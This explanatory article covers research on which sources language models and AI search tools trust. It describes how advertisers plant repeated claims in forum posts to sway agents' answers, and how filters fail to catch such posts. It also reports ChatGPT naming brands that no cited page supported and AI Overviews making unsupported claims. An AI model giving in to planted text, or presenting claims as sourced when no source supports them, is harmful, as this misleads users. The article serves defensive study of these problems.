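An agent that judged its sources well would give little weight to an anonymous recommendation. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an early test of such judgment, gave models two web paragraphs with opposite answers to a question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

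The models' answers agreed more often with paragraphs that were more relevant to the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to find convincing, had little effect or even reduced agreement. But Wan and colleagues had removed the web addresses, so the models often could not tell a government page from a blog. The tests also used models from 2023, such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-4. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models still used unreliable evidence in their answers without properly adjusting their confidence.

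Schuster and colleagues tested what happens when models do know the source. They used 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. For each pair they calculated

$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability that the model chooses claim $A$. Suppose a model chooses $A$ half the time when it sees no sources. If it chooses $A$ 60 per cent of the time when a government agency supports $A$ and a social media user supports the other claim, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

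Eleven of the 13 models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. The models also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect, so a doctorate would add little weight to a specialist's forum posts.

Repeating a claim could overturn the models' preference for government sources, even when both copies came from the same social media account. When the researchers showed the claim only once but named two accounts that supported it, the models mostly still preferred the government source. The models therefore responded more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed. An advertiser could benefit from pasting the same claim into several threads without persuading anyone else to agree.

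*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' source preferences sometimes completely overrode a text's content. Chen and Koudas found a much weaker response to publishers when models ranked five products from fixed descriptions and third-party excerpts. Revealing the excerpts' publishers changed the top three only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as repeating the prompt did, while revealing the products' brand names changed it 2.1 to 3.3 times as much.

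Zhang told 404 Media that models treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website "almost the same". The two experiments tested different things, which is why this seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues. In Schuster's test, the model had to choose between two claims that could not both be true. An invented restaurant contradicts nothing, so an agent can add it to a list of real ones without rejecting another source. Government agencies also don't publish lists of the best brunch places. A preference for official sources therefore offers the least protection on questions about what to buy, where sellers have the most to gain.

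The risk may be highest for products that the model learned little about in training. Chen and Koudas also studied small companies that sell business software. The odds that ChatGPT named one of these companies were about 40 times as high when a cited third-party page named it, compared with about four times as high for the large internet providers. These are correlations, but they suggest that an unknown company has much more to gain from a forum mention than a famous one.

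ChatGPT often named famous brands from memory. In the home internet study, when it mentioned a brand that the question had not named, no cited page supported the mention 46 per cent of the time. It was also much more likely to include a brand in its searches if it already associated the brand with the question. What a model learns in training can therefore affect which pages it finds later.

### Blocking forum pages

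The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated pages. Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM on all 176 questions with eight platforms blocked, including Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. This stops manipulation through those platforms but also removes honest advice. The agent did not search for replacements, so it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5.

According to the paper's abstract, blocking makes the reports worse, but the average grade fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A language model graded the reports on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and Zhang and colleagues point out that these grades mostly reflect how well the agent's model writes. Someone trying to cancel a contract might not see other customers' experiences, even if the report was just as well written. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much blocking harms readers, and the quality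 of reports from the other two open agents might have fallen more.

Blocking forums would not remove self-interested text either. Most of ChatGPT's citations about home internet already went to companies selling it. Other websites also contain plenty of generated text. In the audit of four search tools, about 16 per cent of the different sources the tools cited were classed as AI-generated by a detector (*User First Intelligence*, 2026).

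A more selective filter would remove only the advertisements. Zhang and colleagues tested a common method that flags text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. The planted advertisements were more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so the filter would have removed honest posts first. Even when the rule was reversed to flag low perplexity, three versions of the method picked the altered extract out of a random pair only 62 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

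Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. They found that a manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more than clean reports on different questions resembled one another. This is a weak test, because two reports on the same question should be similar anyway. A better baseline would have been the similarity between two clean reports on the same question. They did not test account histories, which were the best evidence against the skincare advertisement on Reddit. Their results rule out some simple filters, but a search company with access to more data might do better.

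### Ranking and labelling sources

A search tool can also give forums less weight without blocking them, as Google appears to do. For searches that produced an AI Overview, user-generated pages made up 49.9 per cent of the ordinary first-page results but only 14.2 per cent of the overview's citations. The overview's share was lower in all 19 topics. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of deliberate design, though Google does not publish its rules.

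Whether AI Overviews give readers more credible sources depends on how many links they would otherwise have read. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the overviews' sources averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the whole first page. But when compared within each search, the first three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the overview's sources (0.753 against 0.736). The scale covers only about half of the ordinary results and 60 per cent of the overviews' sources, and it rates websites, not individual pages.

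Citing more credible sources did not reliably reduce the share of unsupported claims in the overviews. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims and found that 11 per cent lacked clear support in the cited pages. Some of those claims may have come from social media pages that the researchers did not collect. Even if those pages supported all of these, about 5 per cent of the claims checked would remain unsupported.

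Another approach is to tell the model where each claim comes from and ask it to consider credibility. Schuster and colleagues found that instructing models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases did not restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning a small model, Gemma-3-4B, worked better. In one comparison, fine-tuning combined with a credibility prompt cut the effect of repetition by 79 per cent and kept 72.5 per cent of the model's original preference for government sources. The method worked on types of source not in its training examples, but the researchers tested it only on short tables of invented facts, not on real search results.

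Source labels have the same weakness as source tags in training, because a label for a whole site applies equally to a nurse's careful reply and the advertisement below it.

Companies have reasons to keep forums in their results. When Google explained the glue answer, it called forums "often a great source of authentic, first-hand information". Its head of search says in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid* that younger users increasingly prefer forums, short videos and creators to traditional publishers, so a search tool that ignored forums would leave out pages that many people want to read.

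Reddit told 404 Media that trying to gain visibility in chatbots can backfire when users notice a post isn't authentic. It also said it will ask suspicious accounts that seem automated to prove a person runs them. Triedman, one of the Cornell researchers, says AI search increasingly depends on the judgment of forum moderators and Wikipedia editors, who are already struggling with the extra spam. Zhang thinks AI companies, whose products give the bad answers, are more responsible for solving the problem than the forums are.
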